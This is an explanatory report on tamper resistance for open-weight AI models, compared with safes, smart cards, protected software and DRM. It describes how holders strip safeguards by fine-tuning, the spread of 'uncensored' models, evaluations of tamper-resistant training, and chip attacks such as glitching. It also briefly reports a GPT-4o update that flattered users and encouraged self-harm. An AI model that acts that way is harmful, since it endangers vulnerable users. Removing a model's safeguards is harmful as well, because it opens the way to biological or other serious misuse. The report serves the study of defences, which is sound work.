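# Lessons for tamper-resistant AI models from DRM, software protection and tamper-resistant hardware

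## Background: open-weight models, their safeguards and older protected products

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. Developers of such models often try to build in safeguards, meaning anything in a model's weights or training that keeps it from helping with harmful tasks, such as planning a biological attack. But someone who wants to remove these safeguards may have the whole model on a private computer. Makers of safes, bank cards, licensed software and copy-protected games face attackers in much the same position. They all sell tamper resistance, which is the effort it takes to remove or defeat a protection when the attacker holds the protected thing.

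### What weights are and what releasing them means

A language model, the kind of AI model behind chatbots, is a very long calculation. A program turns the user's text into numbers, then multiplies and adds them with billions of other numbers, called weights, to predict the text that should follow. The weights start out random, and during training a computer adjusts them slightly after each batch of text, over trillions of word fragments, until the predictions become good. The model's abilities and the limits its developer trained into it are mixed together in the same weights, and an engineer could not point to a line in the finished file as a particular fact or prohibition.

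OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models. The larger one has 116.8 billion parameters in a 60.8-gibibyte file and runs on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Training it took 2.1 million hours of processor time, but copying it only requires downloading the file.

Releasing a model's weights means putting that file where the public can download it, typically on a hosting site such as Hugging Face. Most developers hold back the training data and training code, so "open-weight" describes these models better than "open source", according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Large companies still release models this way. Amazon (2026) published the weights of its model Ergo on 1 December 2026, for customers who want to run a model on their own hardware or customise it with their own data. Ergo has 1.1 trillion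 parameters, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), about nine times as many as the larger gpt-oss model.

People usually customise a model by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on a small dataset to change its behaviour. A hospital might use medical notes, and a law firm might use its old contracts. Anyone with the weights can do this without the developer's permission, and the procedure works the same way when the dataset consists of dangerous requests paired with helpful answers.

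A developer who regrets releasing an open-weight model can do little about it. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI products. In April 2025 outside evaluators found that an update to GPT-4o, a closed-weight model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version on its own servers. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. A hosting site can delete its copy, which makes casual misuse harder, but anyone who saved the file or finds it on another site can still use it. The developer can also release a corrected version, but nobody has to install it.

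The developer of an open-weight model also cannot monitor how people use their copies. People reach a closed-weight model through its developer's servers, either in a chat application or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests. Controlling this access gives the developer what the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls "a rich toolkit". The developer can filter inputs and outputs, check who its customers are, watch for patterns of abuse and close accounts. It can do none of this with a copy on a private machine. Developers can publish filter programs along with the weights, and these help against accidents and unskilled misuse, but whoever runs the model can leave them out. A safeguard meant to hold against a capable opponent therefore has to be in the weights themselves.

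### Three families of safeguard

The most familiar safeguard is refusal training. After the main stage of training, in which the model learns most of its information, the developer trains it further to decline harmful requests. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss for a wide range of content, including requests for illicit advice. Refusal training changes how the model responds but does not remove the information needed for a harmful answer, so an attacker who fine-tunes the model only has to reverse the change in its responses.

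A more ambitious family of methods tries to make the model resist later fine-tuning, or to suppress an ability it already has, which researchers call unlearning. To build resistance, a developer can simulate an attack during training by fine-tuning the model on harmful material, measuring how far the attack succeeds, and adjusting the original weights so that the same attack would succeed less well. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes one unlearning method, circuit breaking, which trains the model on harmless and harmful texts together. The training keeps the model's internal signals where they were on harmless texts, but on harmful texts it pushes them at right angles to their original direction, with the aim of disrupting the calculation that would have led to a useful answer. These methods can also make the model less useful for some legitimate work, since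 some of the biology that helps a weapon-maker also helps a vaccine researcher.

The remaining approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that there is nothing to suppress afterwards. The training text runs to hundreds of millions of documents, too many for any team to read. O'Brien and colleagues therefore used another language model to draw up a list of suspicious terms from 24,453 documents on risky areas of biology. A simple text search kept every document that contained fewer than two of the terms, which was more than nine in ten. The rest went to a small classifier, a program trained on labelled examples (some labelled by experts) to tell worrying documents from ordinary biology, and the researchers dropped whatever scored above a threshold. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model itself. In a stricter version, they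 skipped the classifier and dropped every document the text search flagged, about 8% of the total, accepting that much of it was harmless.

Filtering the training data means that an attacker cannot revive dangerous knowledge the model never learned, and must find suitable material and teach it from the beginning. However, a user can still paste a dangerous document into the conversation and ask the model to work from it. Developers can also combine safeguards. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered the training data, especially for hazardous biological knowledge, and also trained the model to refuse harmful requests. Measurements of how long safeguards last under attack differ enormously from one method to another.

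### The determined holder

The attacker who matters most for these safeguards is the determined holder, who has a copy of the model, unlimited private access to it, and a reason to spend time and money on it. OpenAI warned about this kind of attacker when it wrote of open-weight models that "determined attackers could fine-tune them to bypass safety refusals", and that the company could not then add protections or withdraw access.

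Someone who attacks a model through its developer's servers can only send text and read the replies. They may find a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get around the model's refusals, but every attempt can leave a record, and the developer can slow down or close the account or quickly fix the weakness. Someone who has a copy of the weights can inspect every intermediate step of the calculation and alter any weight. If an attempt ruins the model, they can load a clean copy and try again, unobserved. The developer also can't update copies that others already hold, so the safeguards in those copies have to withstand every technique invented after release.

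Customers can fine-tune closed-weight models too when a company sells fine-tuning as a service on its own servers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that customers can use such services to override a model's safeguards. The company running the service can still inspect the training examples and refuse the job.

People determined to misuse an open-weight model may also lack the skill or resources to do it. Tse and colleagues, from the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, sort the people who might misuse such a model into four groups. Ordinary users don't change the weights and rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools. Skilled developers fine-tune with public software on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain the entire model and build systems around it. Well-resourced actors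 have data, money and computers comparable to those of the original developer. Size is some obstacle for the first two groups. If Ergo were stored as compactly as gpt-oss, it would take up roughly 600 gigabytes and need eight processors, where gpt-oss needs one of the same kind. Eight processors are a serious expense for an individual but a minor one for a criminal business or a state.

### Four older products

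**Safes.** A safe protects cash, jewellery or papers from a burglar who has got into the building and is alone with the safe. The burglar may bring drills, grinders or a cutting torch, and may know the exact model and how it is built. The main constraint is time, because an alarm, a guard or the morning staff will eventually interrupt the work. A break means opening the door or making a hole large enough to get the contents out, however much noise or damage that causes.

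**Smart cards.** A smart card is a plastic card with a small computer chip in it, such as a bank card or a phone's SIM card. The chip is a secure element, which means it is designed to keep keys secret from whoever holds it. A key is a secret number that the card uses to prove to a bank or phone network that it is genuine. The attacker may be a thief or the lawful cardholder, such as a pay-television subscriber who wants to sell copies of the card. An attacker breaks the card by reading out the key or by making the chip do something its rules forbid, such as approving a payment without the right PIN.

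**Protected software.** Companies ship programs containing things they do not want customers to see or change, such as a licence check, an encryption key or a method that a competitor would like to copy. Customers run the program on machines they control, so they can edit it, pause it at any instruction and look through its memory. A common defence is obfuscation, which means rewriting a program to be harder to understand without changing how it behaves. An attacker defeats obfuscation by extracting the secret or by altering the program so that it runs without the check.

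**Copy-protected media and games.** Films, electronic books and games often come with digital rights management (DRM), technical locks that limit how a buyer can use or copy a work. Typically, the seller encrypts the work, and an approved player decrypts it only under set conditions, such as on a registered device. The paying customer is also a potential attacker, and to play the work, their equipment must hold both the encrypted copy and, at some point, the means of decrypting it. A break is a copy that plays without the lock, which for games is called a crack. Publishers worry less about the person who makes a crack than about the people who download it instead of buying the game.

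### First breaks, repeat breaks and the puzzle

The first-break cost of a protected product is the effort to find and prove an attack once. The repeat cost is the effort for someone else to apply a known attack to another copy. Suppose a hobbyist buys a dozen bicycle locks of one model, saws several of them open to study the mechanism, and after a month of evenings finds that a strip of metal cut to a certain shape will release the bolt. The month, the ruined locks and the hobbyist's skill make up the first-break cost. If the hobbyist then posts a video of the method, the repeat cost for a thief who watches it is a strip of metal and half a minute with each bicycle. Laboratories that evaluate smart cards score the two costs separately.

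After the first successful attack, repeating it is much easier for some products than for others. A burglar who has learned the weak point of a safe still has to carry tools to the next one and spend time opening it. With a game, the first attacker can share the crack as a file, and others only have to download it. The same can happen with open-weight models. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can strip a model of its safeguards and publish the result, and ordinary users can then run it without having to remove the safeguards themselves. The main thing those users still need is the hardware to run the model.

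In the long run, hardly any of these protections has kept out determined people who had the product in their hands. Skilled people open safes, read keys out of chips, remove licence checks and crack games. Manufacturers know this, and so do buyers, who have money at stake and keep paying for protection anyway. Banks still buy safes, and insurers consider a safe's grade when they decide how much cash to cover. Card issuers ask for chips with certificates from independent laboratories. Game publishers pay for copy protection that they expect to be cracked.

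One explanation is that they are paying for cost imposition, which means making an attack more expensive or slower without claiming to make it impossible. Casper and colleagues argue that an attacker can undo any safeguard on an open-weight model with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so practical techniques "can only hope to make harmful forms of fine-tuning sufficiently onerous". They also think it is unclear whether developers can make these models resistant enough to meaningfully hinder misuse.

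## Three views of what the precedents show

People who have studied safes, copy protection and AI safeguards draw three conclusions from this long run of eventual failures. On the cost view, a breakable protection is still worth having, because most attackers lack the skill and money of the strongest. On the one-break view, a lock that comes with the thing it protects only delays attackers, and the first person to break it can pass the result to everyone else. On the system view, a lock is useful when other measures support it, such as an alarm, a way to cancel or replace a compromised product, or a court.

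### The cost view

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, arrived at the cost view after finding weaknesses in other ways of preventing harmful use of AI models. Export controls on specialised chips make it harder to train a large model but do little to stop people adapting an existing one. A licence that forbids harmful uses works only if someone finds the violators and a court has jurisdiction over them. Users of the image generator Stable Diffusion could delete the few lines of code that ran its content filter, and one posted a tutorial on doing it in five seconds. Meta gave its Llama model only to approved applicants, but someone had leaked the model on the file-sharing network BitTorrent by the time the paper was presented in August 2023. The paper concluded that the weights of powerful models will eventually become public, so developers should make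 the weights expensive to misuse. It still favoured keeping the imperfect measures, because each raises an attacker's costs somewhat.

Their goal was to make harmful fine-tuning so expensive that an attacker "would rather start from scratch than use the pretrained model". They turned this into something a researcher can measure. A person who adapts a finished model to a new task normally needs far fewer examples than a person who starts with random weights. The advantage of having the finished model, in slightly simplified notation, is

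advantage(*n*) = *S*(released model, *n*) − *S*(random model, *n*)

where *S* is the best score an attacker can reach on the harmful task with *n* training examples and a fixed budget for trying different fine-tuning settings. If the advantage is zero or less, downloading the model has given the attacker no head start. Henderson and colleagues defined a similar measure for the computing power that an attacker saves, but they tested only the version for data.

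Henderson and colleagues ran their test on a very small language model and a collection of professional biographies. They wanted the model to identify a person's profession but be useless for identifying the person's gender, a task that stood in for a government trying to pick out members of a minority. They replaced all the pronouns with "they" to make gender harder to learn from a few examples, then trained the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. When they played the attacker, trying 50 combinations of settings in each search, they identified gender about as well as they did with a random model. This result, which they call a first step, meets their criterion almost exactly, but only for one harmful task that they had chosen in advance and on a model far smaller than any chatbot. A simpler method, which removed information about gender without simulating any fine-tuning, did not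 hold the attacker back.

Two years later, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried a related method on a chatbot model with 8 billion parameters. They hoped to stop attackers who can change any weight but have only enough computing power for perhaps 500 steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples. They assumed that nobody would use a large fraction of the computing power that went into the original training, since anyone able to do that could train an unprotected model.

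They then attacked their own model in 26 ways and tested it on multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, where guessing scores 25%. The unprotected model scored 70.5%. After the attacks, models with other safeguards recovered to between 61% and 66% on average, while theirs reached only 35.2%. The protection also lowered the model's score on questions from unrelated subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%. But Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found that small changes to the attacks could make this defence, and another like it, far less effective.

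A weak safeguard can still stop a weak attacker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, though highly motivated malicious actors remain a concern. How much this helps depends on the kind of harm. Suppose ten groups are thinking of misusing a model, and the expense of removing its safeguards discourages nine of them. If they were planning online scams, fraud will fall by roughly nine-tenths. If each was planning a biological attack that could kill thousands of people, the remaining group may be enough for a disaster, and it is probably the one with the most money and determination. The safeguard still makes disaster less likely, but by less than nine-tenths.

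### The one-break view

In *Microsoft Research DRM talk*, the science fiction writer and campaigner Cory Doctorow (2004) told Microsoft's researchers that copy protection cannot work. He compared it with ordinary secret writing, in which a general sends a coded message to a friend who has the key, and an enemy who intercepts it has only the scrambled text. With a DVD, the customer is both the receiver and the attacker, and already owns a player with the key inside. Doctorow said that attackers break such systems within minutes or days, and only rarely take months. He blamed this on the attacker having the key, which defeats even a perfect cipher, rather than on bad engineering.

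This argument fits refusal training better than it fits filtering the training data. A model trained to refuse resembles the DVD, since the dangerous knowledge is still in the file. With filtering, the developer can leave out what the attacker wants. A DVD without the film would be worthless, but a model that never learned how to grow dangerous viruses can still write contracts and fix software.

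The security specialist Bruce Schneier explained in his newsletter (*CRYPTO-GRAM, May 15, 2001*) why a safe can succeed where copy protection fails. A safe that keeps out 99.9% of burglars is good, because a burglar from the other 0.1% will rarely try to open it. Copy protection on a song or game with the same success rate is nearly worthless, because the one hacker in a thousand who can break it can write a program that lets everyone else do the same. Schneier called this "the ability of software to encapsulate skill".

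If 1,000 randomly chosen burglars each attack a different safe of this kind, about one safe will open. If 1,000 randomly chosen people attack the same game, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 63%, and with 5,000 people it is more than 99%. If whoever succeeds shares the result, all of them can have the game. Hobbyists who break copy protection for fun usually do share it, but a terrorist group that had removed a model's safeguards would have good reason not to.

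Doctorow also rejected the argument, often made by sellers of copy protection, that their locks are only meant to stop ordinary customers. A customer who can use a search engine doesn't need to break a lock, because someone more skilled has already put an unlocked copy online. Microsoft researchers had made this point before him in what he calls the Darknet paper. He told the story of a mother who tried to copy a *Toy Story* DVD onto videotape so that her children wouldn't ruin the disc, but a copy-protection signal spoiled the recording. A gadget that removes the signal sold for about $10, but she had never heard of it. Doctorow expected that next time, instead of buying the film, she would download a pirated copy.

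Schneier conceded a little more in another essay, *The Fallacy of Trusted Client Software*, where he accepted that almost any protection works against the average user and that decryption in secure hardware might delay professionals by a few years. He expected a software-only player to last a matter of weeks. Unprotected copies of Stephen King's e-book *Riding the Bullet* appeared even sooner, two days after its release.

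There are already signs of the same sharing with AI models. Casper, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported in the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (2025) that a search of Hugging Face finds about 7,000 models labeled "uncensored" or "abliterated", the words hobbyists use for models whose safeguards they have removed. The count is good evidence that people will remove safeguards and give away the results, but weaker evidence about models with tougher protection, since refusal training is so easy to undo. AI agents that write and run code are also making skill easier to pass on. They can do more and more of the engineering that fine-tuning requires, so a beginner with a good agent may not need to wait for an expert to publish a model without safeguards.

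Even a safeguard that met Henderson and colleagues' goal would weaken with time. If an attacker will pay no more than it would cost to train a similar model from scratch, no safeguard can impose a higher cost than that. That limit falls as chips get cheaper and training methods improve, while the released copy stays the same.

Qi and colleagues share some of this pessimism about open-weight models, but their claim is narrower than Schneier's or Doctorow's, and they do not conclude that a durable safeguard is impossible. They treat protecting these models as a worst-case problem, in which the developer has to stop every adversary because a single failure could lead to critical harm. They warn that tests can easily make safeguards seem more durable than they are. They also acknowledge that a defence might be valuable because it makes attacks harder on average, even if it does nothing about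 the worst case.

### The system view

Designers of physical security plan a sequence of steps: deter intruders, detect those who come anyway, raise the alarm, delay the intruders, and respond. Thick steel gives the police time to arrive, but in an abandoned house it would only slow the burglar down. On this view, it makes little sense to judge a lock without asking what happens while someone is attacking it.

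Testing and repair are also part of the system. Anderson's *Security Engineering* describes the IBM 4758, the leading commercial cryptographic processor of the early 2000s. A cryptographic processor is a small computer in a protected case that keeps secret keys and does the encryption for a larger machine. The 4758 was the first commercial product to earn the US government's highest grade for tamper resistance. That made it an attractive target, and Anderson and his students worked hard to attack it between 2000 and 2005. Despite the grade, they found bugs, and IBM fixed some of them in a later processor that was otherwise much the same. Customers who bought the newer processor therefore benefited from the attacks on the old one. AI developers can also learn from attacks and build a better safeguard into their next model. But unlike a bank buying a processor, someone who wants to misuse a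 model will prefer the version with the known weakness.

Schneier scorns copy protection but takes a system view of security in general. In the same newsletter he compares computer networks with armies. He argues that a bunker makes bombs less effective but does nothing to the bomber, and that companies often get more for their money from monitoring their networks than from adding another wall. In *The Fallacy of Trusted Client Software* he says that no technology will stop professional pirates, and that society should catch them as it catches people who counterfeit handbags. Supporters of the one-break view and the system view can therefore agree about a lock that has to work alone. They still disagree about how much support a lock can get after its maker has handed it over.

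For open-weight models, most of that support has to come before release. Casper and colleagues sort the methods into five stages of a model's life, beginning with filtering the training data and training the model to resist tampering. Tampering evaluations follow, in which testers get the weights and try to remove the safeguards, so that the developer learns what an attacker could do before deciding whether to publish. The developer can then release the model in stages, starting with partial access, and change its plans if people use the model in unexpected ways. In one version that Casper and colleagues describe, the developer publishes some of the model's layers, the successive steps of its calculation, and keeps the rest on its own servers. This would preserve some control, but researchers still have to show that such an arrangement can be secure, efficient and competitive. Users would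 also depend on the developer's servers, which would remove part of what makes an open-weight model attractive.

After a full release, the remaining methods mainly gather information. Investigators can try to work out which published model a suspicious one came from and who altered it, and developers can make this easier by putting a hidden mark in each copy. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) acknowledges that watermarks and records of origin make it harder to stay anonymous but cannot prevent misuse, and that sophisticated attackers often get around them. It argues for these measures, and for safety tests before release, as parts of a larger system with several layers.

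This is a much weaker system than the one around a bank's safe, where an alarm brings a guard while the burglar is still drilling. A trace turns up only after someone has altered the model and perhaps used it, and nothing gives a warning while an attacker fine-tunes a model on a private computer. The response therefore has to come from people with no connection to the model, such as the police or companies that check orders for dangerous biological materials. Casper and colleagues leave such non-technical measures outside the scope of their paper but accept that they may be crucial too.

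### Who compares AI models with older products

Much of the comparison between AI models and older products is inferred from separate bodies of work. Schneier and Doctorow wrote about music, films, books and games, long before anyone released a capable open-weight language model. Anderson's account of the 4758 is about hardware. Casper and colleagues argue from research on AI models and how people share them.

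Qi and colleagues make the comparison explicitly, citing the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. They use it as an example of an honest, limited claim, and they want developers of AI safeguards to be equally clear about which attackers and methods they have tested against. They do not argue that 15 minutes, or any other delay, would be as useful for a model as for a safe.

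Henderson and colleagues do not rest their case on DRM or hardware. They mention software piracy when discussing a different policy, reporting another researcher's argument that export controls on general-purpose models would fail because people could get around them in the same ways they pirate software. They also expect attackers to learn to overcome some of their techniques and recommend combining them with other protections, which brings them close to the system view. Peter Henderson, the paper's first author, later co-authored work with both Qi and Casper. The three views differ in emphasis more than they divide researchers into rival camps, and the same researcher can hold one view about scams and another about biological weapons.

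### Five questions

The choice between the three views depends on five questions, and the answers can differ from one product to another.

1. Can anyone measure what it costs to defeat a protection, and is that cost high enough to discourage the people who would do the most harm?
2. Does delaying an attacker do any good when no guard is on the way and the harm could come years later?
3. Does one successful attack serve everyone, or can a maker force each new attacker to start again?
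4. Can software protect itself on a computer that the attacker controls?
5. When the technical protection fails, is there a law that will deter people from breaking it or from passing the break on?

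## Safes rated by minutes of attack

Safe-makers can say how long an attack on their safes takes, because laboratories pay skilled people to break into the safes and time the attempts. The TL-15 rating that Qi and colleagues cite comes from the US standard UL 687. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American testing company, runs the tests.

### Net working time in UL 687

A buyer can work out from the name of a UL 687 class which tools the testers used, how long they attacked the safe and which sides they attacked. TL means hand and power tools, TRTL adds cutting torches, and TXTL adds explosives as well. The number is the time in minutes. Testers attack only the door and front face of TL-15, TL-30 and TRTL-30 safes. The suffix x6 means they attack all six sides, and the x6 classes in ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011) run from TL-15x6 to TXTL-60x6.

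The body of an ordinary TL-15 safe only has to meet a construction rule. According to AMSEC's *AmVault TL 15 TL 30 High Security Safe Catalog*, the walls must be equivalent to at least an inch of steel of a specified strength. The safe must also weigh at least 750 pounds (340 kilograms) or come with instructions for anchoring it, because burglars who can carry a safe away can take as long as they need to open it.

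Two testers carry out the attack. American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide* lists the tools they may use for TL-15, including chisels, hammers of up to 8 pounds, pry bars of up to 5 feet and half-inch drills. For TL-30 they may also use power saws and abrasive cutting wheels, according to the dealer Safe and Vault Store. The testers have the manufacturer's drawings and may take the safe apart beforehand. They succeed if they open the door or cut a hole of six square inches through it. A round hole of that size is about 2¾ inches across, and most people would struggle to get a hand through it.

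The 15 or 30 minutes are net working time, counted only while a tool is on the safe. Safe and Vault Store explains that the clock stops whenever a tester changes a drill bit or steps back to think. Pauses depend on how tired or well organised the testers are, so leaving them out gives a better measure of the safe itself. It also makes the rating cautious, because a burglar has to stop for the same reasons, which gives guards more time to respond.

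### Resistance units in EN 1143-1

Testers using the European standard, EN 1143-1, also stop the clock when the tool leaves the safe, but a minute with one tool can count for more than a minute with another. Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014), which reproduces the 2012 European text, has two numbers for each tool. The tool coefficient, or risk factor, represents noise, smoke and anything else that makes detection more likely. It ranges from 5 resistance units a minute for small hand tools to 35 for the heaviest equipment, which testers use only on strongrooms. The basic value is a fixed number of units for the trouble of obtaining the tool, carrying it to the site and knowing how to use it. The testers combine these numbers as follows:

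resistance value = (total minutes × highest tool coefficient) + sum of the basic values

Suppose that the testers open a safe with four minutes of cutting with a medium-sized gas torch and two minutes of levering with a long crowbar. The torch has a coefficient of 10 and a basic value of 28, and the crowbar has a basic value of 7. All six minutes count at the torch's higher rate, so the result, leaving out small additions for nozzles and other accessories, is

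(6 × 10) + 28 + 7 = 95 resistance units.

A safe needs 80 units against a full opening for grade II and 120 for grade III, so this one could reach only grade II. If the testers had opened it in the same six minutes with only a small screwdriver, it would have scored 6 × 5 + 0 = 30 units, enough only for grade 0, the lowest. Both attacks take six minutes, but for one of them a burglar has to bring a torch and risk someone noticing the smoke.

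The testers choose the attack they expect to give the lowest result. They have to try for both partial access, which means making a hole big enough for a block about 12.5 centimetres across, and complete access, which means opening the door or making a hole about 35 centimetres across. Time spent pulling out a jammed tool counts, but time spent clearing debris does not. When testers swing a hammer with both hands, they count the blows and convert them into minutes, so a fast worker gains no advantage. Standards Malaysia usually recommends grade V, which requires 270 units against complete access, for international banks and expensive jewellers. Reaching 270 units with only the torch from the example would take about 24 minutes of cutting.

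The 2019 European edition, *Secure storage units*, replaced the 2012 text but kept the measurement of operating time and the calculation of resistance values. Laboratories that test smart cards also assign points for time, equipment and expertise.

### Why minutes alone can mislead

*Classification concepts in Burglary Standardization* (2020), by the European Security Systems Association (ESSA), compares the ideas behind more than 50 burglary standards. It describes four concepts, not counting tests by machine, which laboratories mostly use for parts such as glass and locks.

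| Concept | What decides the class | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Construction rules, such as the thickness of the walls | Any manufacturer can follow them without a laboratory | A burglar who learns to open one product can open others like it |
| Time | Minutes of resistance | Buyers can easily compare classes | A minute counts the same whatever the tool |
| Tool | The set of tools that testers may use | Buyers can choose protection against a particular kind of tool | The number of tools an attack needs makes no difference |
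| Risk | Time, combined with the difficulty and risk of using each tool | It comes closest to a real burglary | Buyers need an explanation, and experts must agree on subjective values |

ESSA has several objections to ratings in minutes alone. Laboratory staff are usually several times faster than burglars, because they test safes regularly, study the drawings and get several tries. They also concentrate on whatever tool is quickest, so a buyer who worries only about crowbars also pays for protection against other tools. The rating doesn't count the supplies used, although breaking into one safe may use up a single grinding disc and another several. ESSA also cites UL 291, an American standard for the safes in cash machines. Levels 1 and 2 are both rated at 15 minutes, but the testers use different tools for each, and ESSA considers a level 2 safe at least four times as secure.

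These objections apply only partly to UL 687, which ESSA describes as a mixture of design, time and tool concepts. A buyer who knows the difference between TL-30 and TRTL-30 therefore knows more than the number of minutes. ESSA prefers the European method, but the paper's author also works on such standards. The paper acknowledges that the values for each tool are compromises between experts, so a figure of 95 resistance units is less exact than it looks. The experts also have to recheck the values every few years because they can go out of date.

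### What the minutes are good for

In *Safecracking for the computer scientist* (2004), Matt Blaze, then at the University of Pennsylvania, argued that computer security has nothing as precise as these ratings. He observed that computer scientists usually classify systems as secure, insecure or unknown, and have few useful ways to compare two systems in the same category. People who design physical security assume that an attacker can open any safe, and they ask how long the attack would take, what resources it would need and how much evidence it would leave.

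Blaze admits that these ratings can look "disturbingly weak". UL's best ratings are for 15, 30 and 60 minutes. The General Services Administration, which rates safes for the US government, certifies them against forced entry for either 10 minutes or zero. But the testers work in a laboratory with the best equipment on the market. In the field, Blaze writes, opening even a container rated at zero minutes may take an hour or more and attract considerable attention.

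A safe may therefore last longer than its rating. It may also be opened sooner, if someone invents a better tool after the test. Blaze gives an example from safe locks, which have their own ratings. A skilled person can usually find the combination of the most common type in 30 to 60 minutes by turning the dial and noting tiny changes in how it moves. A laptop-controlled device, then new to the market, was said to do this in about 20 minutes. Blaze considers the ratings useful mainly for comparing safes, and as rough minimum times only until someone has a better tool.

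The ratings are precise enough for planning. If a safe resists drilling for 30 minutes, its owner can arrange guards and alarms so that nobody with a drill is alone with it for longer than that. The maker needs only enough steel to resist attack until someone arrives. EN 1143-1 applies the same idea by requiring safes of grade III and above to have a hole for an alarm cable or another way to connect one.

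US drug regulations also link delay to a response. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Physical security controls for non-practitioners* (2002), a manufacturer or distributor could keep small quantities of the most tightly controlled drugs in a safe that resisted forced entry for 10 man-minutes (a man-minute is one person working for one minute). If the type or quantity of drugs required it, the safe also needed an alarm that went directly to the police, a security company or a control room staffed around the clock.

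This planning fails if the burglar can stop and continue another day. Blaze warns that someone can work out a combination over several visits without leaving evidence, and that most commercial safes have locks vulnerable to this attack. A night cleaner who spends ten minutes at the dial each evening might open a TL-30 safe without staying long enough on any visit to worry a guard.

### Relockers

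Some safes have relockers, which make a clumsy attack harder to finish. When triggered, a relocker jams the door bolts, so the door stays shut even if the burglar then defeats the lock. The most common kind reacts when someone hammers on the dial to knock the lock off the back of the door. Others contain a link that melts in the heat of a cutting torch. Some of the most expensive safes have a plate of tempered glass that sets off the relockers if a drill goes through it.

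The relockers in a mass-produced safe are in predictable places, so an expert can avoid them, and Blaze thinks they are mainly useful against novices. Makers of more expensive safes may put relockers in random positions that differ from safe to safe, so an expert can't learn where they are by opening others of the same model. The expert's only prudent option is then a slower method, such as drilling through more of the hardplate, the toughened layer that protects the lock. This makes the expert's best possible time longer and easier to predict.

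An expert breaking into a safe has to be careful because a mistake makes the rest of the job harder, and there is no identical safe to practise on. A trap hidden in an open-weight model would be in the same place in every copy, so an attacker who set it off could load a fresh copy and avoid it.

### Who comes for a downloaded model?

The minutes on a safe's label are useful because the alarm goes off at about the time the attack begins. Fifteen minutes of resistance is enough if a guard can arrive in ten. Fine-tuning a downloaded model sets off no alarm, so the attacker is like a burglar who has taken the safe home and can work on it for as long as they want.

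Outsiders such as suppliers of biological materials may still be able to respond, but they may not see a suspicious order until months after the attack on the model. Better safeguards that delay the attacker by another day give the supplier no extra time to respond, because it does not yet know about the attack. A company that rents out processors might notice sooner, unless the attacker owns a suitable computer.

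The tool coefficients in the European formula would therefore mean little for a model. They represent noise, smoke and fumes, and a computer adjusting a model's weights produces no more of these than one doing harmless work. The basic values apply better, since an attacker still has to obtain hardware, data and expertise. These requirements can make an attack more expensive, but they do not limit the time an attacker has, and researchers usually rate a model's resistance in money or training steps.

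Such a rating is also likely to go out of date sooner than a safe's. Engineers understand steel well, and Blaze notes that the basic design of combination locks has hardly changed in a century. Methods of attacking AI models are much newer, and Qi and colleagues found that small changes to them can still make a big difference.

Attacks on safes are also hard to repeat on a large scale. Blaze reports that one drilling point works on almost every modern commercial safe with the usual kinds of mechanical lock, apart from a few expensive models with glass plates, so keeping that point secret adds little protection. But anyone who uses it has to get into a building with a drill and risk arrest each time. Blaze contrasts this with computer attacks that bring a "high-value and easily replicated benefit" at little cost or risk. Removing a model's safeguards is more like the computer attacks, because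 the stripped model is easy to copy.

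## Smart cards and secure chips: how they were broken and why they stayed in use

A thief can take a smart card home, so no guard or alarm limits how long an attack can last. This makes a smart card a closer analogy to an open-weight model than a safe is. Researchers and criminals have broken into one generation of secure chips after another, sometimes with very cheap equipment, but banks, phone companies and governments have kept buying them.

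### Cheap attacks, 1996 to 2002

In the mid-1990s, chipmakers made strong claims about their products' tamper resistance that few outsiders had checked. Anderson and Kuhn (1996), in *Tamper Resistance*, reported that Kuhn had broken the Dallas DS5002FP, a processor used in payment terminals and pay-television equipment. A European government agency had described the Dallas series as the most secure processors on general sale. The chip kept its program encrypted in ordinary memory outside the processor and decrypted each instruction when it needed it. Kuhn sent the processor scrambled instructions and watched how it reacted until he knew enough to make it output its own memory, without having to break the encryption. He used a personal computer and about $300 of parts, and took less than three months.

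IBM had sorted attackers into clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organisations, and Kuhn's attack needed only a clever outsider. Anderson and Kuhn had little hope that any chip could resist a funded organisation. A senior official who read their draft agreed that a designer can at most impose cost and delay on a capable, motivated opponent. Anderson and Kuhn thought it mattered most whether the opponent could get unsupervised access to the device. Banks, for example, used a PIN-checking machine whose protection a visiting engineer could easily disable, but they did not consider this a problem because they kept the machine in a supervised computer room.

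A year later, in *Low Cost Attacks on Tamper Resistant Devices*, Anderson and Kuhn (1997) proposed measuring tamper resistance by the time and money an attacker needs to break a protection. They also described glitch attacks, which seem to have come from pay-television hackers. A very brief disturbance to a chip's power supply or clock can make the chip carry out the wrong instruction and, for example, skip a password check. Hobbyists could build the equipment for these attacks at home.

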